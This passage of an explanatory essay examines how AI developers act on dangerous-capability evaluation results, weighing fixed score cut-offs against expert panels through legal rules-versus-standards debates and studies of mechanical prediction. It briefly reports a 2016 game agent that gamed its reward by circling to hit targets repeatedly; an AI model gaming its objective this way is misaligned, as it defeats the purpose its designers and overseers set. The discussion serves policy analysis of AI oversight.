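# Fixed rules and expert judgment in acting on AI evaluation results

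## How evaluation results are tied to deployment decisions

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems. The companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, run these tests before they release a new model and often during its training. The results help them decide whether to release the model, to whom, and under what safeguards. Each of these three has published a safety framework, a policy on which capabilities it tests for and what it will do about the results. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, surveys twelve such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

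A developer can commit in advance to act if a model reaches a set evaluation score, or it can ask a group of people to decide based on the score and everything else they know. In practice, developers mix the two approaches, and the mix has changed considerably since 2023.

### From a threat to a release

Suppose a developer has trained a new language model and wants to sell access to it. The developer starts with a threat model, a specific account of how someone could use the model to cause a catastrophe. In this example, a person with an undergraduate biology degree wants to grow and spread a known pathogen, and uses the model as a tutor to get past the steps where amateurs usually fail.

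The developer derives a capability threshold from the threat. This is a level of ability, mostly described in words, at which the developer needs stronger safeguards. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the threshold is the ability to "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets it at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, meaning help beyond what they could have got from the tools of 2021. Nobody can observe either ability directly, since that would mean letting novices try to build a weapon.

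The developer picks tests that approximate the real task. A set of questions about troubleshooting laboratory work is cheap, and software can mark it. In an uplift trial, novices attempt part of the task, some with the model and some without, and the experimenters compare how far they get. This costs far more. METR reports that Anthropic tested its Claude 3.7 Sonnet model with uplift trials, a public biology benchmark called LAB-Bench, and tests of whether the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages, from the first idea for a weapon to its release. In all such tests, testers must draw out as much ability as a determined attacker could, usually by using a version of the model that rarely refuses and giving it the best tools available. Even then, OpenAI treats any one round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

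Suppose the developer settles on 200 questions and treats a cut-off of 160 correct answers as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. The threshold concerns what a person could do in the world with the model's help, while the cut-off is only a test score. A model could reach the cut-off and still be useless to a novice in a laboratory, or fall short of it and still be useful in some way that no question covered.

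Someone with the authority to do so then determines whether the model has reached the threshold. If it has, the developer puts the matching safeguards in place before the release. These might be filters that block dangerous answers, checks on who gets access, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). If the safeguards are not ready, the developer delays the release. If the model has not reached the threshold, the developer releases it with ordinary protections.

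### Red teaming and if-then commitments

Developers looked for problems in their models before they had set procedures for tying the results to deployment decisions. In red teaming, which is still standard practice, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful output from a model. The developer then trains the behavior away or adds a filter. But early red teaming findings had no fixed consequences. The company decided at the time how serious a finding had to be to delay a release.

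METR says it introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023. The early policies centered on if-then commitments, in which a developer promises that if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer will have certain safeguards in place before going further. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a third-party digest of a company announcement, calls these "conditional, or if-then, commitments." The developer makes the promise before it knows the evaluation result and, ideally, before it has a finished product whose release depends on it.

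Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Sixteen companies agreed to write their own at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. Of the twelve policies METR compared in December 2025, nine contained capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks signatories to define measurable risk tiers.

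Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to refer both to classes of models and to the safeguards those models needed. Since October 2024 an ASL has meant only a set of safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determine when a model needs them. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. That May it applied the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model required them. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July has four thresholds: making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, making novel ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and automating research and development.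 For each, Anthropic lists its own plans alongside more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following alone. It still uses the name ASL-3 for protections already in place. For future capabilities, it now describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make, because it found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid".

OpenAI (2023) introduced the first Preparedness Framework in December of that year. The second version, from April 2025, tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research itself). Each area has two levels. A model at High significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and a model at Critical opens a qualitatively new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars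 in damage. High capability requires safeguards before deployment, and Critical capability requires them during development as well. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive or a delegate, who decides. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both GPT-6.2 models, Astra and Sol, are also Critical in cybersecurity and are High in biology and chemistry, while only Astra is High in self-improvement.

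### A borderline result

The imaginary model described earlier answers 156 of the 200 test questions correctly, or 78 percent, which is four questions short of the cut-off. A bright-line rule requires only a check of facts named in advance, so the developer releases the model with ordinary safeguards without further discussion.

Now suppose the developer gives the same result to a panel of biologists, security staff and test designers, and asks them whether the model could significantly help a novice. They notice that the model refused to answer six questions, and that without those the score is 156 out of 194, or 80.4 percent, which is above the cut-off. They also calculate that a 200-question test has a margin of error of nearly six points in either direction (at the usual 95 percent level), so it can't reliably distinguish this model from one exactly at the cut-off. One of the biologists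 has spent two days with the model and thought its advice on a failed cell culture was excellent. This panel may well conclude that the model has reached the threshold.

Other evidence could lead a panel to the opposite conclusion. For example, a dozen of the questions might closely resemble exercises on public websites, so the model may have memorized the answers, and novices in a small uplift trial might have got no further with the model than without it. The panel would then agree with the rule about the release, but for reasons the rule doesn't include.

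Lawyers call a version of this choice rules versus standards. Developers' approaches fall at various points between the two. OpenAI sets cut-offs for its automated tests beforehand and calls them "indicative thresholds", but its determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If a model stays below every cut-off, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks the capability. The group may also ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified tests and began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. METR singles out xAI and Magic, two smaller developers, for their heavy emphasis on quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft instead chose qualitative thresholds for flexibility.

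### Where discretion enters

Discretion is the freedom to choose an outcome that no rule dictates. A developer can have plenty of it without convening a panel, because people exercise discretion when they choose the test, set the cut-off, read the result, and interpret or amend the commitment. Even a developer that follows its cut-off exactly used discretion to set it and to choose the test.

If the imaginary developer had run an uplift trial instead of the 200 questions, its model might have come out clearly on one side. Frameworks often leave the choice of test open. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that OpenAI does not discuss the details of its capability evaluations in the framework, so the company can presumably replace a test without amending it. Anthropic did specify tests, but dropped them in 2024. It argued that predefined tests might miss emerging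 risks or be too conservative, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. In a review of its first year under the RSP, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that it had already replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy evaluation, although on one reading of the policy it should have amended the text as well. The company believed the new tasks were a better measure of the same thing, which was work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

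Whether a developer sets a threshold at 160 correct answers or 140 depends on how much margin it wants between a worrying score and a dangerous model, and on whether it would rather delay a harmless model or release a harmful one. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that testing would identify a model well before further scaling made it dangerous. In one domain, the company had not explicitly designed its evaluations to establish that buffer, and its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It relied on observation and rough estimates, and then removed the figure from the policy.

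The six refusals in the example are a matter of interpreting the result, as are doubts about whether the testers tried hard enough. The same review by Anthropic found that some evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company judged the risk of a substantial underestimate to be low, which may be right, but the scores alone could not establish it. Interpreting results has since become harder. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and added that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, relying on both test results and expert assessments.

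People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about what its developer promised, such as whether a preview for fifty business customers counts as deployment, or how much help is "significant". At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, decides how to interpret it. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group settles doubts about whether the framework covers a model at all. The February 2026 version of the RSP had a threshold about compressing two years of AI progress into one, and readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the pace at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. A company could double its researchers' productivity well before it doubled the pace of progress, so a model might have crossed the threshold on only one reading. Anthropic settled on the pace of capabilities in an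 April revision.

Finally, the developer can change the commitment. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outsiders with a say in who sits on the board. The RSP went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. One early amendment changed what happens when a model reaches a certain level of ability to replicate itself and adapt without human help. This would originally have triggered stricter safeguards automatically, but after October 2024 it prompted more testing and faster preparation. At OpenAI, amendments go through the same steps as deployment decisions. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" its framework again.

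If the imaginary developer's model had scored 165, the developer could also have raised the cut-off to 170 before the release and then truthfully reported that the model was below it. An outsider who saw only the new cut-off could not tell whether the developer had raised it because it had found mistakes in the answer key or because the launch was a week away.

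## Choosing between a rule and a standard

A rule, such as "do not exceed 55 miles per hour," attaches a consequence to facts specified in advance, so applying it takes little more than checking whether those facts are present. A standard, such as "drive safely," sets a goal or describes a quality and leaves someone to work out what it requires in the situation at hand. A cut-off score on a biology test is close to a pure rule, while a promise to keep the risk from a model acceptably low is close to a pure standard.

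Legal writers have compared rules and standards for about a century, mostly for courts and legislatures. They could usually assume that one body writes the rule or standard, others must obey it, and a third party judges whether they did. With frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time), a single company often does all three, so some of the legal arguments apply to it much better than others.

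### Two accidents at railway crossings

Nathan Goodman was driving a truck in daylight toward a railway crossing he knew. A building hid the track to the north until he was about twenty feet from the first rail, and he had slowed to five or six miles an hour. A train going at least sixty hit the truck and killed him. His widow sued the railroad and won before a jury. The railroad appealed, arguing that Goodman's own carelessness had caused his death, a finding that would have left her with nothing under the law of the time. Her lawyer replied that Goodman had a second and a half to act once he could see past the building, and that no fixed standard could settle what was prudent at every crossing.

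In the US Supreme Court's *Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Company v. Goodman* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes decided for the railroad. A driver who cannot otherwise be sure whether a train is dangerously near, he wrote, must stop and get out of the vehicle, although stopping and looking will usually be enough. Holmes accepted that juries generally decide what due care requires. But he thought that when a standard of conduct is clear, it "should be laid down once for all by the Courts." (What he called a standard here is what later writers would call a rule.)

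Seven years later the Court had to apply this to John Pokora, an ice dealer in Springfield, Illinois. Pokora stopped before a crossing with four tracks and looked north, but box cars on the first track blocked his view of the main line. He heard no bell or whistle. He drove on, still listening, and a passenger train hit him. The trial judge directed a verdict for the railroad, and the appeals court agreed, relying on Goodman's case.

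In the US Supreme Court's *Pokora v. Wabash Railway Co* (1934), Justice Benjamin Cardozo considered what would have happened if Pokora had got out of his truck to look. A train at thirty miles an hour covers a quarter of a mile in thirty seconds, so a train that was out of sight when Pokora looked could have reached him by the time he had climbed back in and started across. If he had left the truck on the first track, the box cars might have rolled into it. If he had left it at the curb, the main line was so far away that his observations would have been worthless by the time he got there. Cardozo wrote that getting out was "very likely to be futile, and sometimes even dangerous". The Court sent the case back for a jury to decide and limited the earlier decision.

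Cardozo didn't reject fixed rules altogether. He accepted that a judge could find a driver negligent without a jury if no reasonable person could disagree, and he agreed with the result in Goodman's case because Goodman could plainly see the train for eighteen feet. But he objected that Holmes had gone on to set a duty for drivers in general, which the case did not require. Cardozo thought courts should be especially careful where there is "no background of experience out of which the standards have emerged".

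This warning fits frontier AI well. Drivers had crossed railway lines for decades before 1927, and Holmes still prescribed a precaution that could make a crossing more dangerous. Nobody has a comparable record of AI-assisted catastrophes to show which test scores preceded them. Cardozo's remedy fits AI less well. He could leave the matter to a jury because the jury would meet after the accident and could award Pokora money. If a model helps someone start an epidemic, no later verdict can undo the harm, so somebody, in practice usually the developer, has to judge the model before its release.

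### Vehicles in the park

In Pokora, a clear rule gave a bad result. Rules can also be unclear in borderline cases, and legal philosophers have long studied how the two problems are related.

Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Hart called the clear cases the core of the word's meaning and the doubtful ones its penumbra. In the penumbra, a judge can't deduce the answer from the word "vehicle" and has to think about what the rule is for.

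Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that the same is true in the core. If local patriots wanted to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial, the truck would certainly be a vehicle in ordinary speech. Fuller denied that anyone could tell whether the rule covered it without asking why the rule existed. Schauer (2008), in *Vehicles in the Park*, explains that Fuller was attacking the idea that language alone can fix a core, and would have had little quarrel with the penumbra. Another of Fuller's examples is a law against sleeping in railway stations. At three in the morning, the police find a passenger who has dozed off sitting upright while waiting for a late train, and a man who has settled in for the night with a blanket and pillow but is still awake. Read literally, the law applies only to the passenger.

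In legal terms, this law is over-inclusive because it covers cases its purpose does not, and under-inclusive because it misses cases its purpose does. Schauer's book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) explains why this happens to almost every rule. The rule-maker has a purpose, such as keeping a restaurant pleasant, and picks a category that often goes with trouble, such as dogs. But some dogs would bother nobody, and a ban on dogs doesn't keep out a customer who shouts. A longer and more careful rule would reduce the mismatch, but the rule-maker can't foresee every case.

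Whether a rule is too broad or too narrow depends on its purpose as well as its wording. Winter and Bullock show this with Hart's ban on vehicles in a park in *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article from the research institute LawAI. If the only aim is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the ban is too broad, because many vehicles emit none. If the only aim is to stop loud music, it is too narrow, because most loudspeakers aren't in vehicles.

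If the restaurant lets the waiter admit quiet dogs, the waiter is applying the rule's purpose directly instead of following the sign on the door. On Schauer's account, people are following a rule only if they stick to it in at least some cases where it gives the wrong answer. They may have good reasons to do so. A speed limit, for example, is much easier to follow and enforce than an instruction to drive safely, even though some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others dangerously at 50.

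The imaginary developer whose model scored 156, four answers short of its cut-off of 160, is in the same position. If its panel of experts may set the cut-off aside whenever the panel has better evidence, the developer has a standard with a number attached. That may be a sensible arrangement, but the developer shouldn't then tell outsiders that it is bound by the number. (There are arrangements in between, such as a presumption that the score decides the matter unless someone produces strong evidence against it.)

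### Counting the costs

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice as an economic question of when to work out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this before people act if they write a rule, whereas a standard leaves it to a court afterwards, so people must predict what the court will decide. Rules therefore cost more to write, but standards cost more to use, both for the people who need advice on how to behave and for the officials who judge them. People who find the advice too expensive will rely on guesses, some of which will be wrong.

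Rules make sense for situations that come up often. If thousands of factories dispose of the same chemical, a detailed rule saves each of them from commissioning its own study of what "safe disposal" means. Writing such a rule for a rare chemical that one factory uses once would waste the regulator's time.

Suppose a rule takes 100 units of work to write and 1 unit each time someone applies it, while a standard takes 20 to write and 5 per use. After *n* uses, the rule has taken 100 + *n* units and the standard 20 + 5*n*. The totals are equal at 20 uses, when each is 120. The rule takes less work overall only if it will be used more than 20 times.

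Suppose the technology changes so fast that someone must write a new rule after every ten uses, at the full price of 100 each time, while the standard's wording can stay the same.

| Number of uses | Rule that lasts | Rule rewritten every 10 uses | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 105 | 105 | 45 |
| 10 | 110 | 110 | 70 |
| 20 | 120 | 220 | 120 |
| 50 | 150 | 550 | 270 |
| 100 | 200 | 1,100 | 520 |

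The rewritten rule always costs more in total than the standard, however often people use it. The rule saves 4 per use, so each version would have to last more than 25 uses to recover the 100 spent writing it. If a revision cost only 30, however, every further ten uses would cost 40 under the rule and 50 under the standard, and the total costs would be equal at 50 uses.

A developer that tests five major models a year against four capability thresholds makes 20 determinations a year. In this example, a rule would only just save as much work in its first year as it took to write, and only if nobody had to rewrite it. The nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy came about four months apart on average, and in four months this developer would make about seven determinations. Some revisions may not have changed a threshold, so this probably overstates how quickly a threshold goes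 out of date, but it suggests that frontier AI is closer to the rare chemical than to the common one.

Automated tests are different because a developer can run them on many intermediate versions of a model during training, which might mean using the same cut-off hundreds of times. On Kaplow's reasoning, the developer should use fixed cut-offs to screen models with little effort and save expert judgment for the few final decisions. OpenAI's combination of "indicative thresholds" and "holistic judgment" looks roughly like this.

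Kaplow also separates when a law's content is decided from how complex it is. A rule can be complicated too, and people who call rules crude and standards subtle are usually comparing a simple rule with a complicated standard. The developer could specify beforehand that it will exclude refusals from the score, discard questions that appear on public websites, and run an uplift trial whenever the result falls within six points of the cut-off. This would deal with most of what the panel noticed about the model that scored 156, but not with problems that nobody thought of before the test.

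A standard can also turn into something like a rule over time. When a court explains how it applied a standard, later courts and people subject to the standard can rely on the precedent. AI developers could build precedents the same way by publishing the reasons for each decision, but those precedents would be useful only as long as new models resemble earlier ones closely enough for the old reasons to apply.

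The cost of writing and applying norms is probably not the main consideration in frontier AI anyway, because mistakes are so expensive. Suppose that a wrong decision costs 1,000, whether it delays a harmless model or releases a dangerous one. A rule that is wrong 4 percent of the time then has an expected cost of 41 per use (40 for mistakes and 1 for applying it). A careful panel that is wrong 2 percent of the time costs 25. A panel that is wrong 6 percent of the time, because its members are eager to release, costs 65. The extra 4 that it takes to convene a panel hardly matters, and the choice depends on how accurate the panel is. (In reality the two kinds of mistake could differ enormously in cost, which would make the direction of the panel's errors matter as well.)

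In Kaplow's model, a court gives a standard its content after people have acted. A developer's panel meets after training and testing but before release, so it has most of the information a court would have and can still prevent the harm. This is an advantage over both Holmes's rule and Cardozo's jury. But unlike the jurors in Pokora, who had no stake in the railroad, the panel works for the company that wants to release the model, and it already knows what the release is worth.

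### Predictability, fairness and abuse of power

Other legal writers focus less on cost and more on how rules and standards affect the relationship between officials and the people under them. *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication* (Kennedy, 1976) describes the purest kind of rule as an instruction to an official to respond in a fixed way to a list of easily recognized facts. A standard refers directly to one of the law's aims, such as good faith or fairness. According to Kennedy, the two great virtues of rules are that they restrain officials from acting arbitrarily and let people know where they stand. For instance, if the law lets people make binding contracts at 21, a judge can't release a particular 25-year-old from a contract for seeming immature. But the same law holds some immature 25-year-olds to contracts they don't understand and stops some sensible 19-year-olds from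 making binding contracts at all.

Rules also help people who want to do as much harm as they legally can, since they can see exactly where the line is and stay just on the permitted side. Kennedy thought disputes over legal form were tied to a deeper moral and political conflict, in which individualists tend to prefer rules and people who favor duties of mutual concern tend to prefer standards. The link between standards and mutual concern seems less useful for AI, because a company that favors broad standards for itself may be acting from concern for others or may simply want more freedom.

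Kathleen Sullivan's *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (1992), an essay on the US Supreme Court, describes how supporters of rules and supporters of standards can appeal to the same values. Rules are fair in that everyone who meets the same description gets the same treatment, while standards are fair in that an official can treat people differently when there is a relevant difference that a rule would ignore. A rule restrains power by narrowing an official's choices, but an official who only applies a rule can blame whoever wrote it. A standard may force the official to admit to making a choice and give reasons for it.

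Cass Sunstein, in *Problems With Rules* (1995), adds that rules sometimes shift discretion to where it is harder to see. If a law fixes the sentence for a crime, the judge can't adjust it, but the prosecutor can still choose which charge to bring. Similarly, if a developer sets a strict cut-off, staff who are convinced that a model is harmless may choose a test run that it passes as the official one. Under an open standard, they would at least have to argue that the model is harmless.

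Predictability matters to AI developers for somewhat different reasons than it does to drivers. A driver needs to know beforehand how a court will later judge an action, whereas a developer that interprets its own policy can ask its own staff. However, its security staff may need months to protect model weights against theft, so they can't wait until after testing to learn that a model needs the protection. Governments, customers and competitors also need to know what will happen at a given result. A fixed trigger helps all of them even if it isn't a very accurate measure of danger.

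Fairness is only partly a reason to prefer rules here. A developer that treats two of its own models inconsistently wrongs only the people whom the inconsistency endangers. But if two companies both promise to act when a model gives novices "significant" help, and one interprets the word more strictly, that company bears the cost of delays while its competitor sells a similar model. A common rule would prevent this if someone other than the two companies applied it.

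The argument about abuse of power changes the most when applied to voluntary safety frameworks. Kennedy's rules restrain officials because a legislature wrote them and the officials can't rewrite them. Under a voluntary framework, the company writes the rule, employs the people who judge whether it complied, and can amend the rule even while it is being applied. Such a rule gives the company little protection against its own later temptations, a problem economists call time inconsistency, but the rule does provide a record. If the company promised to act at 160 correct answers and then released a model that scored 165, outsiders who know both numbers can see that it departed from the promise and ask why. If it promised to avoid "unreasonable risk", they would have to reconstruct its whole assessment before they could object.

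Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards assumes that everyone knows what it costs to comply, but a developer knows far more than outsiders about its models and the cost of safeguards. Under a standard, it can use this knowledge to argue that a precaution was impractical or a danger remote, and outsiders are badly placed to judge those claims. A rule leaves less room for such arguments, which is perhaps the best reason to accept one that is somewhat inaccurate.

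So a developer has good reasons to prefer a standard when it has few decisions to make and its models change quickly, but the public has cause to want others involved in applying it.

### Principles first and rules later

Governments face the same choice when they regulate AI, though the terms differ. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) compares rule-based regulation, where policymakers specify the required behavior in advance, with principle-based regulation, where they state an aim and companies decide how to meet it. "Frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" would be a principle. A requirement to test every frontier system for dangerous capabilities before release would be a rule, and a requirement to follow a particular testing protocol would be a more specific one. The first of these rules still leaves the company plenty of discretion, because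 it doesn't specify what the company must do with the result.

Other industries have long used both rules and standards. The official US safety manual for microbiology laboratories assigns biological agents to Biosafety Levels and lists precautions for each, including where to put sinks for handwashing. Anthropic modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on these levels. The manual was written after long experience of laboratory work, however, whereas Anthropic wrote the levels from ASL-3 upward for models that did not yet exist. An example of a standard comes from British financial regulation, which requires firms to show that treating customers fairly is central to their business.

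Schuett and colleagues list advantages on both sides that largely match the legal literature: rules give companies more certainty and make enforcement cheaper, while principles cope better with change. They add that policymakers can write a good rule only if they already know what good behavior looks like, a point particularly relevant to new technology. With a principle, they can leave companies to find out, and companies have a reason to invent better safety measures. Rules can also encourage box-ticking or outright gaming. Their example is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that recognized emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

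They recommend starting mainly with principles and moving toward rules over time, though some requirements could be rules from the start. Meanwhile, they recommend that regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, and that governments urgently build up their own expertise. The right level of detail may also differ between a statute, a regulation and a voluntary industry standard. A legislature might require developers to manage catastrophic risk and leave the test protocols to a body that can update them every few months, which would reduce the burden of rewriting in the earlier example.

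This advice depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues state openly:

- The risks are poorly understood and changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still immature.
- Developers are in the best position to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and access to information.
- Regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules.
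- Developers can cope with uncertainty about what the law requires.

If some of these are false, they write, heavier use of rules might be better.

The assumptions about developers' incentives and regulators' expertise make close oversight essential to the proposal. If a developer's interests diverge from the public's and the regulator can't tell whether the developer's account of a model is right, a principle leaves the decision to the developer, which has the most reason to decide against the public interest. A voluntary framework with no outside reviewer has the flexible language that Schuett and colleagues recommend for the early years, but lacks the supervision meant to make that flexibility safe.

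When the move toward rules would come is also unclear. Anthropic has so far moved the other way, away from prespecified tests and fixed lists of controls. US nuclear regulation, a much older field, also became more principle-based over time. The advice could still be right, since Schuett and colleagues tie the move to better understanding of the risks, and that understanding may not have kept up with the models. But experience does not automatically produce firmer rules, because people may also learn from it that their rules were measuring the wrong thing.

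California's Senate Bill 53 partly avoids the difficulty of setting thresholds. It holds large developers to the frameworks they publish, so the state does not have to know the right thresholds itself. The law makes it harder for a developer to ignore its own framework, but gives less protection against a developer whose framework is vague.

### When a proxy stops working

Speed limits work because speed is a reasonably good proxy for danger and is easier to measure. Winter and Bullock study rules whose proxies fail. They call this failure governance misspecification, adapting a term that AI safety researchers use when a system does not do what its designers intended. In their example, OpenAI researchers in 2016 trained an AI agent to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming it would collect them by finishing the course. Instead, the agent scored more by driving in circles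 and hitting the same targets repeatedly.

A rule is misspecified when it fails to achieve its purpose, either because the drafters chose the proxy carelessly or because the technology changed. A rule that is only slightly over- or under-inclusive is not misspecified. For example, a 55 mph speed limit catches some safe drivers and misses some dangerous ones, but it still serves its purpose well enough to be worth having.

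The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 shows how a determined party can exploit a loophole. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons "in orbit" around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed a missile that entered an orbital path but came down on its target before completing a full circle. The missile did not violate the treaty, because an object is not in orbit until it has gone around at least once, but it could approach the United States while avoiding existing early warning systems. In 1979, the Soviets agreed to a ban that covered such missiles.

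In other cases, a loophole appeared without anyone looking for it. The US Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act in 1992, expecting digital tape recorders to be in every home soon. The act required royalties on equipment that made digital copies of music, but its definition of a digital recording left out anything stored on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court found that the act did not cover the device because it copied music only from hard drives. The court acknowledged that this would "effectively eviscerate the Act", since anyone could avoid the royalties by passing the music through a computer first.

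A proxy can also fail by covering too much. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 banned technology designed to break the encryption on copyrighted works. One of its architects was thinking of "black boxes", physical devices with hardly any legitimate use. But pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to computer code and even to web links to it. This raised free speech problems that Congress had not anticipated.

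AI regulation relies on proxies of the same kind. Some laws apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, because computation is easy to measure and has tended to correlate with capability. As training methods improve, developers can get the same capability from less computation, and a fixed limit will miss more and more of the models it was meant to cover. Benchmark cut-offs can fail similarly when the questions stop measuring what a novice could do with the model's help.

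Winter and Bullock suggest using fewer proxies, reviewing and updating rules often, and stating each rule's purpose clearly in its text. The older legal debates help to identify the drawbacks of each suggestion. Using fewer proxies makes a rule more like a standard, which is harder for outsiders to check. Frequent updates use up the time and effort that the rule was meant to save, and a developer that updates its own rules has regular opportunities to relax its commitments.

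A statement of purpose takes little effort to write, and it would help with cases like Fuller's truck. If a framework states that its cut-off exists to detect models that could help a novice grow a pathogen, a panel has a principled reason to disregard the score of a model that memorized the answers. But a developer that also decides what the purpose requires can use the same statement to justify disregarding a score of 165.

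## How well experts do when they may override a mechanical rule

In the cost example above, a panel of experts did much better than a fixed cut-off if it erred in 2 percent of cases, and much worse if it erred in 6 percent. Nobody has measured the error rate of panels that judge AI models. But psychologists and economists have compared experts with rules in fields where it eventually becomes clear who was right, for instance when a new employee quits or a released defendant fails to come to court. Most of the experts did worse than the rule, but a minority did better, and researchers know some of what set them apart.

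### Clinical and mechanical prediction

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set out the problem in a 1954 book. Suppose a parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will reoffend, and has the prisoner's age, criminal record, test scores and an interviewer's impressions. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe two ways of making a prediction from such a file. In the clinical method, an expert considers the file informally, perhaps with colleagues. In the mechanical method, someone applies an equation or another fixed procedure that gives the same answer no matter who applies it to the same data.

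The distinction is about how people combine information, not how they collect it. An interviewer may be the only person who can tell that a prisoner is hostile, but the equation can take a hostility rating as an input. Similarly, the biologist who spent two days with the imaginary model could have rated its advice from 1 to 10, and the developer could have fixed the weight of that rating before the test. (Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about what a model can do, which at least turns opinions into numbers.)

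Some of Meehl's contemporaries thought mechanical prediction was wrong in principle. Gordon Allport, another psychologist, argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it doesn't follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of doing so. People who work on frontier AI could make a similar argument, since every new model differs from earlier ones. Meehl treated this as an empirical question and asked which method was right more often.

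*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled 136 studies of predictions about human health and behavior. Mechanical predictions were about 10 percent more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. They were substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. The two were roughly even in the rest. When they are equally accurate, the formula is still preferable if it is cheaper to apply, as it usually is.

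Studies of expert judgment and mechanical rules typically compare an expert working alone with a formula. An expert who sees the formula's answer and only occasionally departs from it might do better than either.

### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting experts override a formula. Suppose a formula based on a professor's past habits gives a 90 percent chance that the professor will go to the cinema tonight. An observer who learns that the professor broke a leg this morning and is in a hip cast should ignore the formula. The formula leaves out broken legs because they are so rare, and nobody needs special skill to see that a professor in a hip cast is unlikely to go.

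Meehl didn't think this justified overriding formulas freely, because experts who are allowed to look for broken legs tend to find too many. Suppose a formula gives yes-or-no answers and is right in 80 cases out of 100. An expert who reversed ten of its answers at random would, on average, correct two mistakes and introduce eight, leaving 74 right answers. The expert improves on the formula only if more than half of the reversed answers were wrong, although only a fifth of the formula's answers are wrong overall.

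A real broken leg easily meets this requirement. In the 200-question test example, the discovery that the model had memorized most of the answers would also meet it, because others can check that specific fact and it directly undermines the score as a measure of what the test is supposed to assess. The biologist's good impression of the model is less like a broken leg, because it could be wrong in ways that nobody would notice.

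### Managers who overrule a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. Turnover was a serious problem. The median worker left after 99 days, and the first several weeks of that were paid training.

The firms bought an online test from a company that had matched past workers' answers to their later performance. The test rated 48 percent of applicants green, 32 percent yellow and 20 percent red. Managers saw the ratings and were encouraged to use them, but could still hire the applicants they preferred. After a firm introduced the test at a location, new hires stayed about 25 percent longer.

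Hoffman and colleagues then examined 91,000 hires by 445 managers to see what happened when managers went against the test. They counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. On average, managers made 22 percent of the exceptions they could have made.

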